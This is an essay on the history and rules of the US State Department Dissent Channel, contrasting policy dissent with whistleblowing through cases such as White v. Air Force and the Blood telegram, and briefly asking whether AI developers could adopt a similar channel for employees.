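# The State Department Dissent Channel and whether AI developers could use one like it

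## Disagreeing with a judgment and reporting misconduct

The Dissent Channel, created in 1971, is a formal way for US State Department employees to tell the Secretary of State and a few other senior officials that they think a foreign policy is wrong. The department must give each message a substantive reply and forbids anyone to punish its author for sending it. The channel is for policy dissent, which means disagreement with a decision or judgment that may be lawful and made in good faith. Whistleblowing, by contrast, means reporting lawbreaking, fraud, abuse or serious danger, usually under a law that protects the person who reports. The US government has far more procedures for whistleblowing than for dissent.

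Suppose a scheduler at a veterans' hospital notices that colleagues are entering false waiting times so that the hospital appears to meet its targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) includes a real example of an investigation into similar allegations against staff at one veterans' medical center.

John White objected to a policy but did not allege that anyone had broken a law. He was a civilian who ran the off-duty education programs at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. In 1991 and early 1992, the Air Force was drafting quality standards for the colleges that taught on its bases, including rules on faculty qualifications, classroom hours, libraries and the collection of statistics. Colleges told White that the standards were academically unsound and too burdensome. He passed this on in February 1992 and argued the case at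 a meeting in May, warning that colleges might pull out and leave lower-ranking airmen with fewer classes. The Air Force, which had consulted outside experts, went ahead with the standards. It moved White to an administrative job outside education at the same pay because it had "lost confidence" in his ability to support the program. This account comes from *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruling that ended more than a decade of litigation over the move.

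An investigator can settle the scheduler's complaint by comparing the entries with the real appointment dates. There was no such record for checking White's objection, only the opposing judgment of other people who also knew about education.

### What an inspector general can take up

The scheduler would naturally go first to the inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. The federal government has seventy inspectors general, most of them working under a 1978 act. The Senate committee behind that act wanted to end the conflict of interest that arises when auditors answer to the managers whose programs they audit. An inspector general can therefore read the agency's records, subpoena documents and take complaints from employees while protecting their identities. The head of the agency cannot block an inquiry, except in some national security cases. Inspectors general investigate what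 a particular employee, contractor or grantee did, and an investigation can lead to dismissal or prosecution.

Inspectors general also carry out audits and inspections, which come closer to policy. According to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Frequently Asked Questions*, one of the three things its inspectors examine at embassies and bureaus is whether the post is achieving US foreign policy goals. The inspectors take those goals as given, so they can report that an embassy is carrying out a policy badly, but it is not their job to judge whether the policy should be carried out at all. Government Executive's *Inspectors General Mark 40th Year Feeling Needed But Stretched* (2018) quotes Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's inspector general and chair of the inspectors general's council, as saying at an anniversary event that inspectors general "are not to settle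 policy disputes or political battles."

The war in Afghanistan was a hard test of that limit. The office of John Sopko, a special inspector general, interviewed hundreds of officials and others about what had gone wrong, and senior diplomats and officers told it in confidence that they doubted the war's aims and its chances. Even so, Sopko testified in 2020 that the office's "Lessons Learned" work did not address whether the United States should be in Afghanistan. *Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), a study of federal dissent procedures written for the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an independent watchdog group, quotes the testimony.

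One reason for this restraint is competence. The law calls for inspectors general with ability in fields such as accounting, auditing, law and investigation. Those skills equip them to find out what happened, but not obviously to decide which side the United States should back in a civil war. Legitimacy is probably another reason. An inspector general who overruled policy would become a rival to the officials whom voters and Congress can hold responsible, and would soon find it harder to investigate those officials credibly.

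The line between disagreeing with a judgment and reporting misconduct is not always clear. The State Department's inspector general includes "making poor decisions" in its definition of abuse, which, read broadly, would cover a good deal of foreign policy. The department's Foreign Affairs Manual separates the two more firmly. The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a version of the manual's section 2 FAM 070, limits the channel to substantive foreign policy matters and allows complaints of lawbreaking, mismanagement, fraud or waste to go to the inspector general. Some complaints fit neither place well. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) quotes a diplomat, Muntean, who wanted a good structure for dissent about how the department treats its own people and found that the channel "exists only for policy concerns."

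### "Debatable among reasonable people"

White's case depended on the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. The act bars reprisal against federal employees for disclosing what they reasonably believe to be evidence of a breach of a law or regulation, abuse of authority, gross mismanagement, grossly wasteful spending, or a substantial and specific threat to public health or safety. White claimed he had disclosed gross mismanagement, and for some years he was winning. In 1994 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases, ruled that the act covered his criticisms because many colleges and other education officers shared them. An administrative judge then ordered the Air Force to return him to his old job.

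The Federal Circuit rejected that reasoning in 1999, holding that it was not enough that others agreed with White. The board had to ask whether a disinterested observer, knowing what White knew or could readily find out, could reasonably conclude that the Air Force's actions were evidence of gross mismanagement. The board then reversed itself and ruled against White, and the court upheld that decision in December 2004.

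Under the 2004 ruling, an employee who calls a lawful policy gross mismanagement must disclose errors so serious that the agency's mistake "is not debatable among reasonable people." The matter must also be significant. The judges based this standard partly on the act's wording, since Congress had replaced "mismanagement" in the earlier law with the stricter "gross mismanagement" in 1989.

The test is less strict than it first sounds. The judges rejected the government's argument that criticism of a policy is protected only if the policy is unlawful or a gross waste of funds. An employee need not show that everyone thought the policy a mistake since, as the court observed, "Not every policy-maker is necessarily a reasonable person." The error need not be blatant either. An employee can also qualify for protection by pointing out that a policy that made sense when it began can no longer be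 reasonably defended. The test does not apply to an employee who reports a breach of law, who needs only a reasonable belief that a breach occurred, even if lawyers could dispute it.

White still lost, and most policy dissent would lose for the same reason. He knew of 22 letters of complaint from 13 institutions, but at least 50 institutions took part in the program, and the complaints were not all about the same things. The Air Force revised the program repeatedly and had dropped it by 1996. A 1995 Air Force report described its benefits as "insignificant when compared to the workload and cost increase." The judges answered that the wisdom of a program can be debatable even on the day it ends, and that the report's own author had testified that reasonable experts could disagree. White's lawyer conceded the same point in court. The later evidence suggests that White may well have been right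 about the standards, but that was not enough to win. A claim like his fails if informed people disagree about the policy, as they do in nearly all serious policy disputes.

The law treats warnings of danger separately. Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, lost her job in 2004 after telling a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staffer what a tight budget meant for her force. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the board was wrong to apply White's test to her warnings about public safety. It should have considered how likely the harm was, how soon it would come and how bad it would be. The court used an example from a 1978 Senate report, in which an engineer at the nuclear regulator who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected, but an environmental official who says that the agency should do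 more for the environment is not. The court sent Chambers's whistleblowing claim back to the board but upheld the misconduct charges against her. A dissenter's warning about a specific, near-term hazard can therefore be protected even when the hazard results from a policy choice, but a warning about speculative or distant harm probably cannot.

Congress has since written the exclusion of policy disputes into the statute. The definition of "disclosure" in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* excludes a communication about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority," unless the employee reasonably believes that it is evidence of one of the listed wrongs. Justice Department lawyers relied on both this wording and White's case in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Unauthorized Disclosures About Prosecutorial Decision-Making and the Whistleblower Protection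 Act* (2020). They advised that a prosecutor who leaks confidential deliberations is not protected merely for disagreeing strongly with a decision or thinking it contrary to the public interest. The lawyers were advising an Attorney General who wanted to discipline leakers, and they read the act narrowly, but on this point they followed settled case law.

The law appeared unchanged five years later. The definition in the U.S. Code still contained the exclusion in May 2025, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2025) restated the act's categories of wrongdoing.

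The act may still protect dissenters in another way. It also covers employees who exercise an "appeal, complaint, or grievance right" granted by law, rule or regulation, and a message through an official dissent channel might count as that. POGO's *Stifling Dissent* reports that the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblower reprisal cases, called this idea "untested." Until someone tests it, a State Department dissenter depends mainly on the department's own promise, which rests on the Secretary's authority to manage the department.

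### What a dissenter can do

The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) lists four options for diplomats who disagree with an order. They can follow it, seek a post it does not affect, use the Dissent Channel or resign. The list should also include arguing within the chain of command and going outside the department.

Most diplomats who disagree with an order still follow it. Federal employees must obey lawful instructions even when their dissent is protected, and the State Department requires its staff to defend US policy in public whatever their private reservations. Employees who comply may also stop voicing their concerns. In 2009, outside reviewers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York described employees who, before the financial crisis, "saw issues but did not respond" and were afraid to contradict their superiors.

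According to The Foreign Service Journal (2023), most dissent at the State Department happens within the chain of command, in memos, meetings, conversations and cables, and the department's rules tell staff to try these first. But the argument passes through supervisors, any of whom may be attached to the policy or worried about annoying someone higher up. The same supervisors write evaluations, which matter because Foreign Service officers, who are career diplomats, must win promotion within set periods or leave.

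A transfer lets the dissenter stop working on a policy they think is wrong, but it doesn't change the policy. It may make the policy harder to correct, because the office loses the person who saw the problem.

A formal dissent channel is meant for objections that have stalled on their way up the hierarchy. It lets employees send an objection past their supervisors to people with the power to act, and it leaves a written record.

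Leaking and speaking out publicly reach a larger audience but carry more risk. In 2012, Lieutenant Colonel Daniel Davis published an article accusing military leaders of deceiving the public about Afghanistan. He got wide press coverage and briefed members of Congress, but little or nothing changed, according to POGO, which has Davis on one of its advisory boards. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect employees who give classified information to the press, so it would not cover much of what a diplomat would want to leak.

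Resignation is the only option that lets a diplomat oppose the policy openly, but it can be used only once and ends any influence the diplomat had inside the department. Some diplomats send a dissent message and also resign, as Ann Wright, John Brady Kiesling and John H. Brown did over the Iraq war.

### Reporting and resolution mechanisms

POGO divides formal channels into two kinds, according to what they require of an agency. A reporting mechanism makes sure that leaders hear disagreements that the bureaucracy might otherwise filter out, but requires little more of them. A resolution mechanism requires the agency to investigate the disagreement and reach a conclusion. The Dissent Channel is the best-known reporting mechanism. The main resolution mechanisms are at technical agencies, including NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which calls its procedure Differing Professional Opinion.

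The split follows the subject matter, because engineers who disagree about a valve can often agree on what evidence would settle the question, while diplomats who disagree about a war often cannot. POGO judged that resolution mechanisms take longer and demand more of senior officials but are much more likely to produce identifiable changes. That is plausible, but POGO relied on interviews and partial records, and many agencies do not publish even how often staff use their channels.

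The State Department's Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary's own policy office, receives dissent messages, distributes them and drafts the replies. The Open Forum, which the department set up in 1967 to bring new views to the Secretary, later took on monitoring the channel. The Office of Inspector General investigates reports that someone has punished a dissenter or exposed a message, but takes no position on whether the dissenter is right.

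AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also make decisions that break no rule but that some of their staff may think are serious mistakes. An employee might object to releasing a model, or to how long it was tested beforehand. Could a procedure like the Dissent Channel work for these companies? Would it be enough for leaders to hear the objection, or would someone have to rule on it?

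## 1967 to 1972: how the Vietnam War produced the channel

Well before the Vietnam War, American diplomats had learned to be careful about disagreeing. In the 1950s, under pressure from Senator Joseph McCarthy and his supporters, the State Department fired or sidelined hundreds of employees, some of them for holding unorthodox views or sending home unwelcome information. Kopp writes in *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service* that the Foreign Service responded with a culture of "timidity and self-censorship."

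Lars Hydle, a young officer at the Saigon embassy in 1967, recalled that the political section reworked reports to make the South Vietnamese government look better than it was. Superiors warned him that negative reports might leak to the press and hurt the policy. As the journalist David Halberstam saw, officers who could not get an honest account to Washington through official channels had a reason to give it to reporters like him.

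The practice continued after the American combat role ended. An officer who had served in two consulates in Vietnam described it in the State Department's *Dissent Message*, sent from the Belgrade embassy in September 1974. The officer had drafted a report on the investigation of a mortar attack on a school. A demonstration had cut the investigation short, and the officer suspected that local South Vietnamese officials had allowed or even planned it. The consulate softened the passage about this suspicion, and the embassy deleted it. Some weeks later the embassy told Washington that the South Vietnamese had spared no effort to make the investigation succeed.

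The department was also losing people because of the war. In 1968 alone, 266 Foreign Service officers resigned, four-fifths of them junior. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, count 39 officers killed in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia between 1965 and 1975, and argue that these losses shaped how a generation of younger diplomats saw the war.

The Open Forum was a volunteer association of younger officers for airing new views. Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave it formal standing in 1967 as part of an effort to modernize the department. A self-study that the department released in 1970 credited Rusk with an interest in new ideas but said he "did not welcome dissent on the Viet Nam issue," as quoted in Time's *The Administration State Looks at Itself*.

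### Macomber's task forces

William Macomber led that self-study as deputy under secretary for administration under Rusk's successor, William Rogers. In a January 1970 speech, Macomber admitted that the department had been "weak in planning, and unenthusiastic about management." The department then set up 13 task forces to propose reforms. Macomber put the number of people involved at 250 in a July 1970 memorandum, which is included in *Managing the Department of State*, the State Department's collection of official documents from the period. So Berndt and Holzer's figure of "more than 50" is too low.

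Macomber believed diplomats would reform themselves better than outsiders could, and would resent criticism less if it came from colleagues. Most of the task forces dealt with ordinary personnel and management questions such as promotion, recruitment, training and the organization of embassies. One took up "stimulation of creativity" and another "openness in the foreign affairs community." By July the task forces had drafted 468 recommendations, which went out to embassies and Washington staff for comment. The final version, delivered to Rogers on November 20, 1970, had 610 pages and about 500 recommendations. One was a general principle that officers should be free to submit a dissenting statement.

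While Macomber's task forces were drafting a right to dissent, the White House was considering a purge of the State Department. In April 1970 Turner Shelton, a former department official, wrote to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, complaining that the department "rewards conformity" and that some of its staff were disloyal to President Richard Nixon. He said those who could not support Nixon's policies should be replaced. Nixon wrote "He's right, of course" on Kissinger's summary and asked for the names of officers who shared his views. In July Shelton prepared a list of people whose loyalty was in doubt. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, then passed on three lists for use in talks with Macomber, one of which named people to remove from key positions.

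According to The Foreign Service Journal (2003), some critics charged that the task forces existed to put a "human face" on decisions management had already made. The charge may be fair for parts of the personnel reforms, but it fits the recommendation on dissent poorly, because by 1970 the president's staff wanted more loyalty from diplomats, not more objections.

### The letter against the Cambodia invasion

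Nixon announced the invasion of Cambodia in April 1970, three months after Macomber's speech. A group of State Department employees wrote a letter to Rogers condemning it. Somebody leaked the letter to the press while it was circulating for signatures. Nixon telephoned U. Alexis Johnson, the department's senior official for political affairs, in the middle of the night and demanded that the signers be fired at once. Johnson put the president off, according to his own account in Bird's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (1984). The signers kept their jobs, though Berndt and Holzer write that the pressure to silence them was intense.

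Historians disagree about how many people signed the letter. *Dissent in the Kissinger Era* (Gurman, 2011) gives 20 Foreign Service officers, Bird gives 50 junior officers, and Berndt and Holzer give more than 50. Kopp gives about 250 State Department employees, including 50 Foreign Service officers. Kopp's count accounts for Bird's figure and Berndt and Holzer's, because counting only Foreign Service officers gives about 50. Gurman's 20 may come from a copy made before everyone had signed, but that is a guess.

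Berndt and Holzer also date the letter to November 1970, more than six months after the invasion, but this is probably a mistake. Gurman and Kopp both place it in April, and Nixon traced his quarrel with the diplomats to that time. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary on December 4, 1970, that Nixon said they had been leaking and "taking on" the president "since Cambodia." The entry appears in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on press leaks.

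One piece of evidence does point to the autumn. The Foreign Service Journal (2003) credits John Irwin, the department's second-ranking official, with resisting a personal demand from Nixon to discipline officers who had joined protests against the war. Irwin took office only on September 21, 1970, so he could not have been the one who resisted in the spring. Nixon may have made a second demand later in the year. That would fit his mood in the same December conversation, when he told Haldeman he would have "heads rolling" at the State Department.

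That week Nixon asked for a record of leaks from the State Department. On December 7 Haig sent him a 23-page list of more than 70 leaks, on subjects from Southeast Asia to arms control, and wrote that they showed "a consistent pattern of dissent." Haig treated leaking and dissent as the same problem, which gave anyone in the department who wanted to defend dissent a strong reason to separate it from leaking.

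Kopp writes that the Cambodia letter produced the Dissent Channel. In *The Dissent Channel of the Department of State*, Langbart (2017), an archivist at the National Archives, grants that Vietnam played a role but calls the channel "a direct outgrowth of the management reform activities" of 1970. The dates support Langbart's account of how the channel started, because Macomber announced his reforms before the invasion. But the task forces did much of their drafting that spring and summer, when everyone in the building knew what had happened to the letter and what the president had wanted to do about it. That very likely had some effect on a group whose assigned subject was openness.

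### The right to dissent and its first test

On February 23, 1971, the department made the recommendation a rule. In Management Reform Bulletin No. 9, it announced a new section of the Foreign Affairs Manual titled "Policy of Openness in Post Management." An officer who still disagreed with a report or recommendation after weighing all views could now submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty."

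This bulletin does not use the term "Dissent Channel", although many people have taken it as the channel's founding. The new section permitted dissent but, as Berndt and Holzer point out, did not establish who could dissent, where a dissent should go or what its recipient had to do.

Six weeks later, diplomats in East Pakistan used that permission. Pakistan then consisted of two territories on either side of India. The Awami League, which had won a majority in national elections, drew its support from the Bengalis of the east. In late March 1971 the central government's army began killing Bengalis to crush separatism. Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka (then spelled Dacca), sent a series of cables describing the killings and urging the US government to condemn them, but it kept quiet.

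On April 6 the consulate sent the message now known as the Blood telegram, which the State Department reproduces as *Telegram From the Consulate General in Dacca to the Department of State*. The signers began by citing the task force proposals on "openness," so they clearly saw themselves as accepting Macomber's invitation. They argued that American policy served neither the country's moral interests nor its national interests. They said their government had failed to denounce the suppression of democracy, denounce atrocities or take forceful measures to protect its own citizens, while "bending over backwards to placate" the government in West Pakistan. It especially galled them that the Soviet Union had meanwhile sent Pakistan's president a message defending democracy and calling for an end to the bloodshed.

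Washington held that the conflict was an internal matter for a sovereign state. The signers replied that a recent American policy paper had defined US interests in Pakistan as primarily humanitarian rather than strategic, so by the government's own account there were few competing interests to weigh against the humanitarian case. They also wrote that this was a conflict "in which unfortunately the overworked term genocide is applicable," and accused their government of what many would consider "moral bankruptcy."

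Twenty people signed the telegram, from the consulate and the local offices of the US aid and information agencies. Berndt and Holzer give the number as seven, but the telegram lists twenty names. That figure may come from a separate letter of the same day, in which nine officials in Washington told Rogers that they shared the telegram's views. Seven of the nine were South Asia specialists from one State Department bureau.

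Blood did not sign, saying it would be inappropriate for the head of the post, but he wrote in an added note that he agreed with the signers and that most Americans there did too. He also argued that the most likely outcome was a Bengali victory and an independent Bangladesh, so it would be foolish to throw away Bengali goodwill through "one-sided support to the likely loser."

### How Washington received the Blood telegram

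The department answered the next day, in a reply that Rogers approved. It noted that reports of atrocities conflicted and listed statements its spokesman had made since March 26. One expressed concern for loss of life, but none dealt with the atrocities the consulate had reported. The dissenters wrote again on April 10, calling the martial law regime in the east one of "dubious legitimacy." They thought it inconceivable that the world could organize a great relief effort for the victims of the previous November's cyclone and then condone the indiscriminate killing of the same people.

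Senior officials were angrier in private than in the formal reply. Kissinger believed the staff had written the telegram to leak it, and later suggested they had given it a low classification so that it would circulate widely in Washington. The department restricted the telegram's distribution after it arrived. Kissinger also recalled Rogers calling it "outrageous" that diplomats were writing petitions instead of reports.

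Joseph Farland, the ambassador to Pakistan and Blood's superior, at first supported his staff's right to express their views and suggested that it was time to review the policy of staying out of Pakistan's domestic affairs. But two weeks later, in a secret message to Kissinger, *Backchannel Message From the Ambassador to Pakistan (Farland)* (1971), he reported a "full-scale revolt" by virtually all the officers in Dhaka and called their reporting "tendentious to an extreme."

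Farland's message was ill-tempered, but he accepted much of Blood's forecast, including that Pakistan would eventually break up. He thought that breaking with its government would push Pakistan toward China and end what little influence the United States had there. He also argued that an independent Bangladesh would be so poor that it would eagerly seek American friendship and aid whatever Washington did in the meantime. The two men disagreed mainly about what followed from a prediction they largely shared, and an investigator could not have settled that disagreement for them.

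The dissenters also did not know one of the main reasons for the policy: Kissinger was using Pakistan's government as a go-between in his secret approach to China. Kopp writes that neither Blood nor Rogers knew this. The people in Dhaka therefore could not rebut that reason, and Rogers, the Secretary who approved the reply, could not have explained it to them. The dissenters could still have been right, since a person might know about the China opening and think it did not justify silence about mass killing. But the secrecy limited what even a frank exchange between the consulate and the department could have achieved.

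The telegram did not change American policy. Washington recalled Blood before his tour was over, and his career never recovered. The Daily Star's *Cables of genocide* attributes the recall to a wish not to anger Pakistan during the American approach to China. Blood had predicted that Bangladesh would become independent, and it did that December. The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), which represents diplomats, gave him its 1971 award for constructive dissent and praised his "intellectual courage" in the citation. According to Kopp, Secretary Rogers led the ceremony, and Blood thought Rogers found it slightly embarrassing.

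The Blood telegram predates the Dissent Channel, although Kopp and others describe it as the channel's first message. Blood authorized it as an ordinary telegram, explaining that his staff considered the matter urgent and had no other means of communication. The staff had only what the February bulletin had promised, and Blood's recall showed that the promise gave little protection.

### The first procedures and what the Open Forum won

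The department announced a procedure on November 4, 1971, in telegram 201473 to all diplomatic and consular posts. The telegram gave the first instructions for submitting a dissent and set the condition that all expressions of dissent should remain "at least in the first instance, in-house."

The chairperson of the Open Forum objected that the department had not committed itself to doing anything with the dissents it received. An officer could follow the instructions exactly and still have the message end up in a file. The forum asked the department to name an action office, which would be formally responsible for dealing with each message. That office would send dissents to a small group of senior officials and respond to the recommendations in them.

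Rogers conceded the main point within six weeks. In a memorandum of December 15, 1971, he made the Policy and Coordination Staff, the forerunner of today's Policy Planning Staff, the action office for the channel. On April 8, 1972, the department sent posts a longer set of instructions, airgram A-3559, which explained how to submit a dissent message and how Washington would handle it. The department's newsletter treated that date as the Dissent Channel's official creation.

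The Open Forum had won a named office with an assigned duty, but no right to have a policy reconsidered or to have someone other than the policy's owners decide whether the dissenter was right. Rogers had also placed the channel with a staff that worked for the Secretary, so the Secretary would be responsible for both a policy and the answer to its critics. The later rules kept that arrangement, which is why the Dissent Channel is a way to report disagreements rather than resolve them.

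Almost everyone dates the channel to 1971, although the department formally created it in April 1972. The main reason is that most of its parts date from 1971. The right to dissent came in February, the first procedure in November and the action office in December. Langbart treats the November telegram as the first announcement. The Blood telegram, the most famous dissent in the department's history, probably also led people to associate the channel with 1971. Even Berndt and Holzer, who give the 1972 date, count the channel's age from 1971.

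Hardly anyone used the channel at first. Bird found no dissents in 1971 and four in 1972, while Berndt and Holzer count five for the two years together. The first came from the diplomat Jack Perry, who objected to the bombing of North Vietnam but had no effect on it.

### Was the channel meant to contain dissent?

Hannah Gurman, a historian of American diplomacy, argues that the Nixon administration created the channel to contain dissent. The condition that dissent stay in-house is the best evidence for her view. Nixon had campaigned in 1968 on a promise to "bring dissenters into policy discussions." By 1970 he faced diplomats who distrusted their own department, and he could not easily fire them without appearing to break that promise. A formal channel let the administration present itself as welcoming disagreement while giving unhappy officials an outlet that the public would never see.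 In The Foreign Service Journal (2011), Gurman concedes that the channel has done little to affect foreign policy, but argues that this failure "reflects the channel's success at quelling internal dissent."

Gurman has good evidence of what officials wanted. In The Nation's *The History of the State Department’s Dissent Channel*, she quotes Nixon complaining to Kissinger that "we have no discipline in the bureaucracy" and promising to get even with officials who defied him. She also quotes Macomber, who said that the right of dissent was very important and that nobody had pushed for it harder than he had, "but we want to keep it in the house." Less than three weeks after the November telegram, the *New York Times* ran a story suggesting that the channel was meant to curb leaks. Some of the people closest to the channel later agreed. In 1984 a working group within the Open Forum described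 a cynical, or "realistic," view of it as "merely a management tool for letting the system vent bottled-up pressures."

Berndt and Holzer see the same secrecy as a strength. They argue that diplomats write more honestly when they know that only a few senior officials will see a message, and that those officials read it more openly when they do not suspect it is meant for the public. In their view, a leak turns an apolitical tool into a political weapon that others can use against the dissenter or the Secretary. They add that most people who use the channel want to change the Secretary's mind, not to embarrass anyone. Both wrote as insiders. Berndt is a historian at the State Department, and Holzer had recently overseen the channel as deputy director of the Policy Planning Staff.

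The experience of Vietnam gives their argument some support. Hydle's superiors suppressed bad news because they feared it would leak, and the suppression encouraged more leaks. A confidential route past those superiors could in principle have interrupted this cycle. Others besides the administration also wanted to keep disagreement internal. An article in AFSA's Foreign Service Journal (1971) accepted that the ways to dissent "within the system" needed improving but insisted that an officer who stayed in the Service had to live by its ethics.

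Macomber's remark fits both accounts, and there is no reason to think he was insincere in either half of it. His July 1971 progress report, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the reforms, described their aim as "to change attitudes and practices" rather than the department's structure. He had been working on openness since before the Cambodia letter. Containment therefore does not explain where the idea of a right to dissent came from. But the department's telegram of November 1971 was close to pure containment, because it told staff to keep dissent in-house without obliging anyone to act on it. The Open Forum saw this defect immediately, and the changes it won made the channel harder to dismiss as only a safety valve.

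Gurman's claim that the channel succeeded in quelling dissent is weaker than her claim about motive. A dissent can fail for reasons unrelated to the channel, as the Blood telegram did before the channel existed. Kopp also argues that the Cambodia letter, written during a national wave of protest, was more a political statement than a reasoned argument from the losing side of an internal debate. People who want the country to know that they object will not be satisfied with a confidential reply, and Kopp thinks the letter would not have been contained even if the Dissent Channel had existed in 1970.

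The argument that confidentiality encourages candor also has a gap. Confidentiality protects a dissenter from the press and members of Congress, but Blood had to fear the readers he was trying to persuade, who had power over his career and would have read the telegram anyway.

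## The rules: who may dissent, who must answer and what is protected

By 1998 the department had expanded its early instructions on dissent into 2 FAM 070, a ten-page section of the Foreign Affairs Manual. The State Department's 1998 edition covers each step, deadline and penalty. Later documents suggest that the channel still runs on much the same terms. The Congressional Research Service described the same procedure in 2017, and The Foreign Service Journal (2022) reported the same deadlines. The State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), the manual's chapter on running embassies, still refers staff to 2 FAM 070. None of these later documents reproduces the section word for word, so the department may have changed some details since 1998.

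Suppose a political officer at an American embassy thinks the United States is wrong to sell armored vehicles to the host country's interior ministry because the ministry's police have been firing on demonstrators.

### From the embassy to the Secretary

The channel is only for views that employees cannot communicate "in a full and timely manner" through regular procedures. So she first has to argue with the head of her section and the ambassador, and try to get the shootings into the embassy's reporting.

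The regular process makes some room for dissent between offices but does little for an officer who disagrees with her own boss. When two offices in Washington disagree about a proposal, the State Department's rules on clearing documents require the office in charge to tell the deciding official about the disagreement and pass on the other office's memorandum.

If the ambassador cuts her passage about the police from a cable, she has a good case for using the channel, because the manual's own example is an unresolved difference of opinion that has kept a view from being reported. Her case would be weaker if the ambassador had sent her full argument to Washington and the Secretary had approved the sale anyway, since on a strict reading her view would already have been reported.

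The department seems to apply the test more loosely than that. Berndt and Holzer write that some dissent messages ask senior leaders to reconsider a decision they have already made, before final action, while others oppose a policy outright or object to how the department is carrying it out. Holzer adds that urgency can justify using the channel before other options have failed.

The officer may first ask the Policy Planning Staff whether the channel suits her case, and the staff must keep the conversation confidential. She can still send a message if the advice discourages her. However, the staff may reject a message that does not meet the criteria, and the rules include no way to contest a rejection. This gives the staff considerable discretion, since people can easily disagree about whether a view has had a full and timely hearing.

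Nobody has to clear what she writes. The rules encourage her to show the message to her supervisors but do not require it. If she made the same argument in a newspaper article, the State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026) would require her supervisor and the embassy's public affairs officer to review it. She would then wait up to 15 working days for the department's public affairs bureau to review it, or longer if other agencies had an interest. Those rules, revised in September 2026, expressly exempt the dissent channel.

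A dissenter can write either a telegram or a memorandum. A telegram's subject line must include the words "Dissent Channel" and no other distribution label, because a wrongly labeled message may be delayed or reach people who should not see it. The channel is confidential, but it is not anonymous, because the standard format opens with the writer's name and post.

The ambassador, or a subordinate the ambassador chooses, must promptly authorize the message for transmission, but this does not imply agreement with it. If the ambassador deliberately holds it up, the officer has grounds to complain to the inspector general. Still, the person who cut her reporting may well learn that she has gone over his head.

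In Washington, the Policy Planning Staff must immediately give copies to five people:

- the Secretary of State
- the Deputy Secretary
- the Under Secretary for Political Affairs, the department's third-ranking official
- the Executive Secretary, whose office manages the paperwork going to the Secretary
- the chair of the Open Forum

The Congressional Research Service's 2017 list leaves out the Executive Secretary, but it describes what happens "in general" and may be less complete. The officer can ask for a wider or narrower distribution. The director of the Policy Planning Staff must consider her wishes but can send the message to other senior officials, including to get help with the reply. The rules don't bar the officials responsible for the vehicle sale from helping to write the reply. They probably often help, since they know the subject best.

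The director must acknowledge the message within two working days and send a substantive reply "normally within 30-60 working days." If the message arrives on the first Monday in March, the officer should have an acknowledgement by Wednesday and a reply between mid-April and late May. The Foreign Service Journal's 2022 summary left out the words "normally" and "working," which made the deadline sound shorter and firmer than it is. The sale does not have to wait for the reply, so the ministry could receive its vehicles first.

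The 1998 text does not define a "substantive" reply. The Policy Planning Staff drafts the reply and clears it with the Open Forum's chair, and the Secretary does not have to sign it. Some Secretaries have done more than the rules require. Berndt and Holzer quote Antony Blinken as saying in 2021 that he was reading and responding to every dissent. They also report that some dissenters have been asked to meet the Secretary or other senior officials, though dissenters have no right to such a meeting.

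### Who and what the channel excludes

Only US citizens who work for the department or certain related agencies may use the channel. Contractors may not, nor may retirees unless the department has rehired them as employees. Under the 1998 edition of the rules, staff of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and of the government's information and arms control agencies could also use it. The department later absorbed the work of the last two, and by 2017 the Congressional Research Service listed only State and USAID.

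The citizenship rule excludes most of the people who work for the department. The Congressional Research Service counted 13,800 Foreign Service and 11,200 Civil Service employees in 2017, against 50,400 locally employed staff, most of whom are citizens of the countries where they work. An embassy's local political assistant may have heard about the shootings first and may understand the police better than any American there, but can only give the officer information for a message, not send one.

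The channel also excludes complaints about management and personnel, unless they bear significantly on foreign policy. Our officer could use it to argue that closing a consulate would leave Washington unable to see what the police were doing, but not to argue that the department had unfairly denied her a promotion. She also could not use it to challenge the classification of a document, and she would need to take a report that someone had accepted a bribe over the vehicles to the inspector general.

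These limits developed over time. Berndt and Holzer write that some early messages dealt with management problems, waste and fraud, before the department's Office of Inspector General opened in 1986 and Congress passed whistleblower laws. Even in the 1990s, when budget cuts prompted many plans to reorganize the department, a relatively high share of messages were about its administration.

Excluding management concerns from the channel is harder to defend than excluding fraud, which the inspector general can deal with. A poor decision about staffing or training may break no rule and still do serious damage. A proposal in the Foreign Service Journal (2021) called for an "Administrative Dissent Channel" that would require the department to respond to such concerns. Neither the department's existing innovation portal nor the Sounding Board, an earlier forum that had closed by then, required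 a response.

### What protects the author

The rules forbid punishing people for using the channel or discouraging them from using it. A supervisor would break the rules just by warning the officer that a dissent message would hurt her career. The officer could report the warning to the inspector general, with a copy to the director of the Policy Planning Staff. The director would inform the Under Secretary for Management and the Open Forum's chair, and would consult the inspector general about the allegation.

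If the complaint warrants it, the inspector general investigates and recommends action to senior officials, but cannot impose penalties. These range from a letter of reprimand to suspension or dismissal. Civil penalties are also possible, as are criminal ones in rare cases. Oddly, the director of the Policy Planning Staff takes part in these consultations even when the complaint is about how that staff handled a message.

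The Foreign Service Journal's *FAM Changes* (2026) reports that the department has since dropped its standard of similar penalties for similar conduct. This may make it harder to predict what will happen to a supervisor who retaliates, and harder for a dissenter accused by supervisors of an unrelated offense to show that the punishment is unusually severe.

The ban on reprisal does not reassure everyone. POGO found in 2020 that many federal employees at the six agencies it reviewed feared retaliation for using dissent channels, although some who had used them reported no reprisal.

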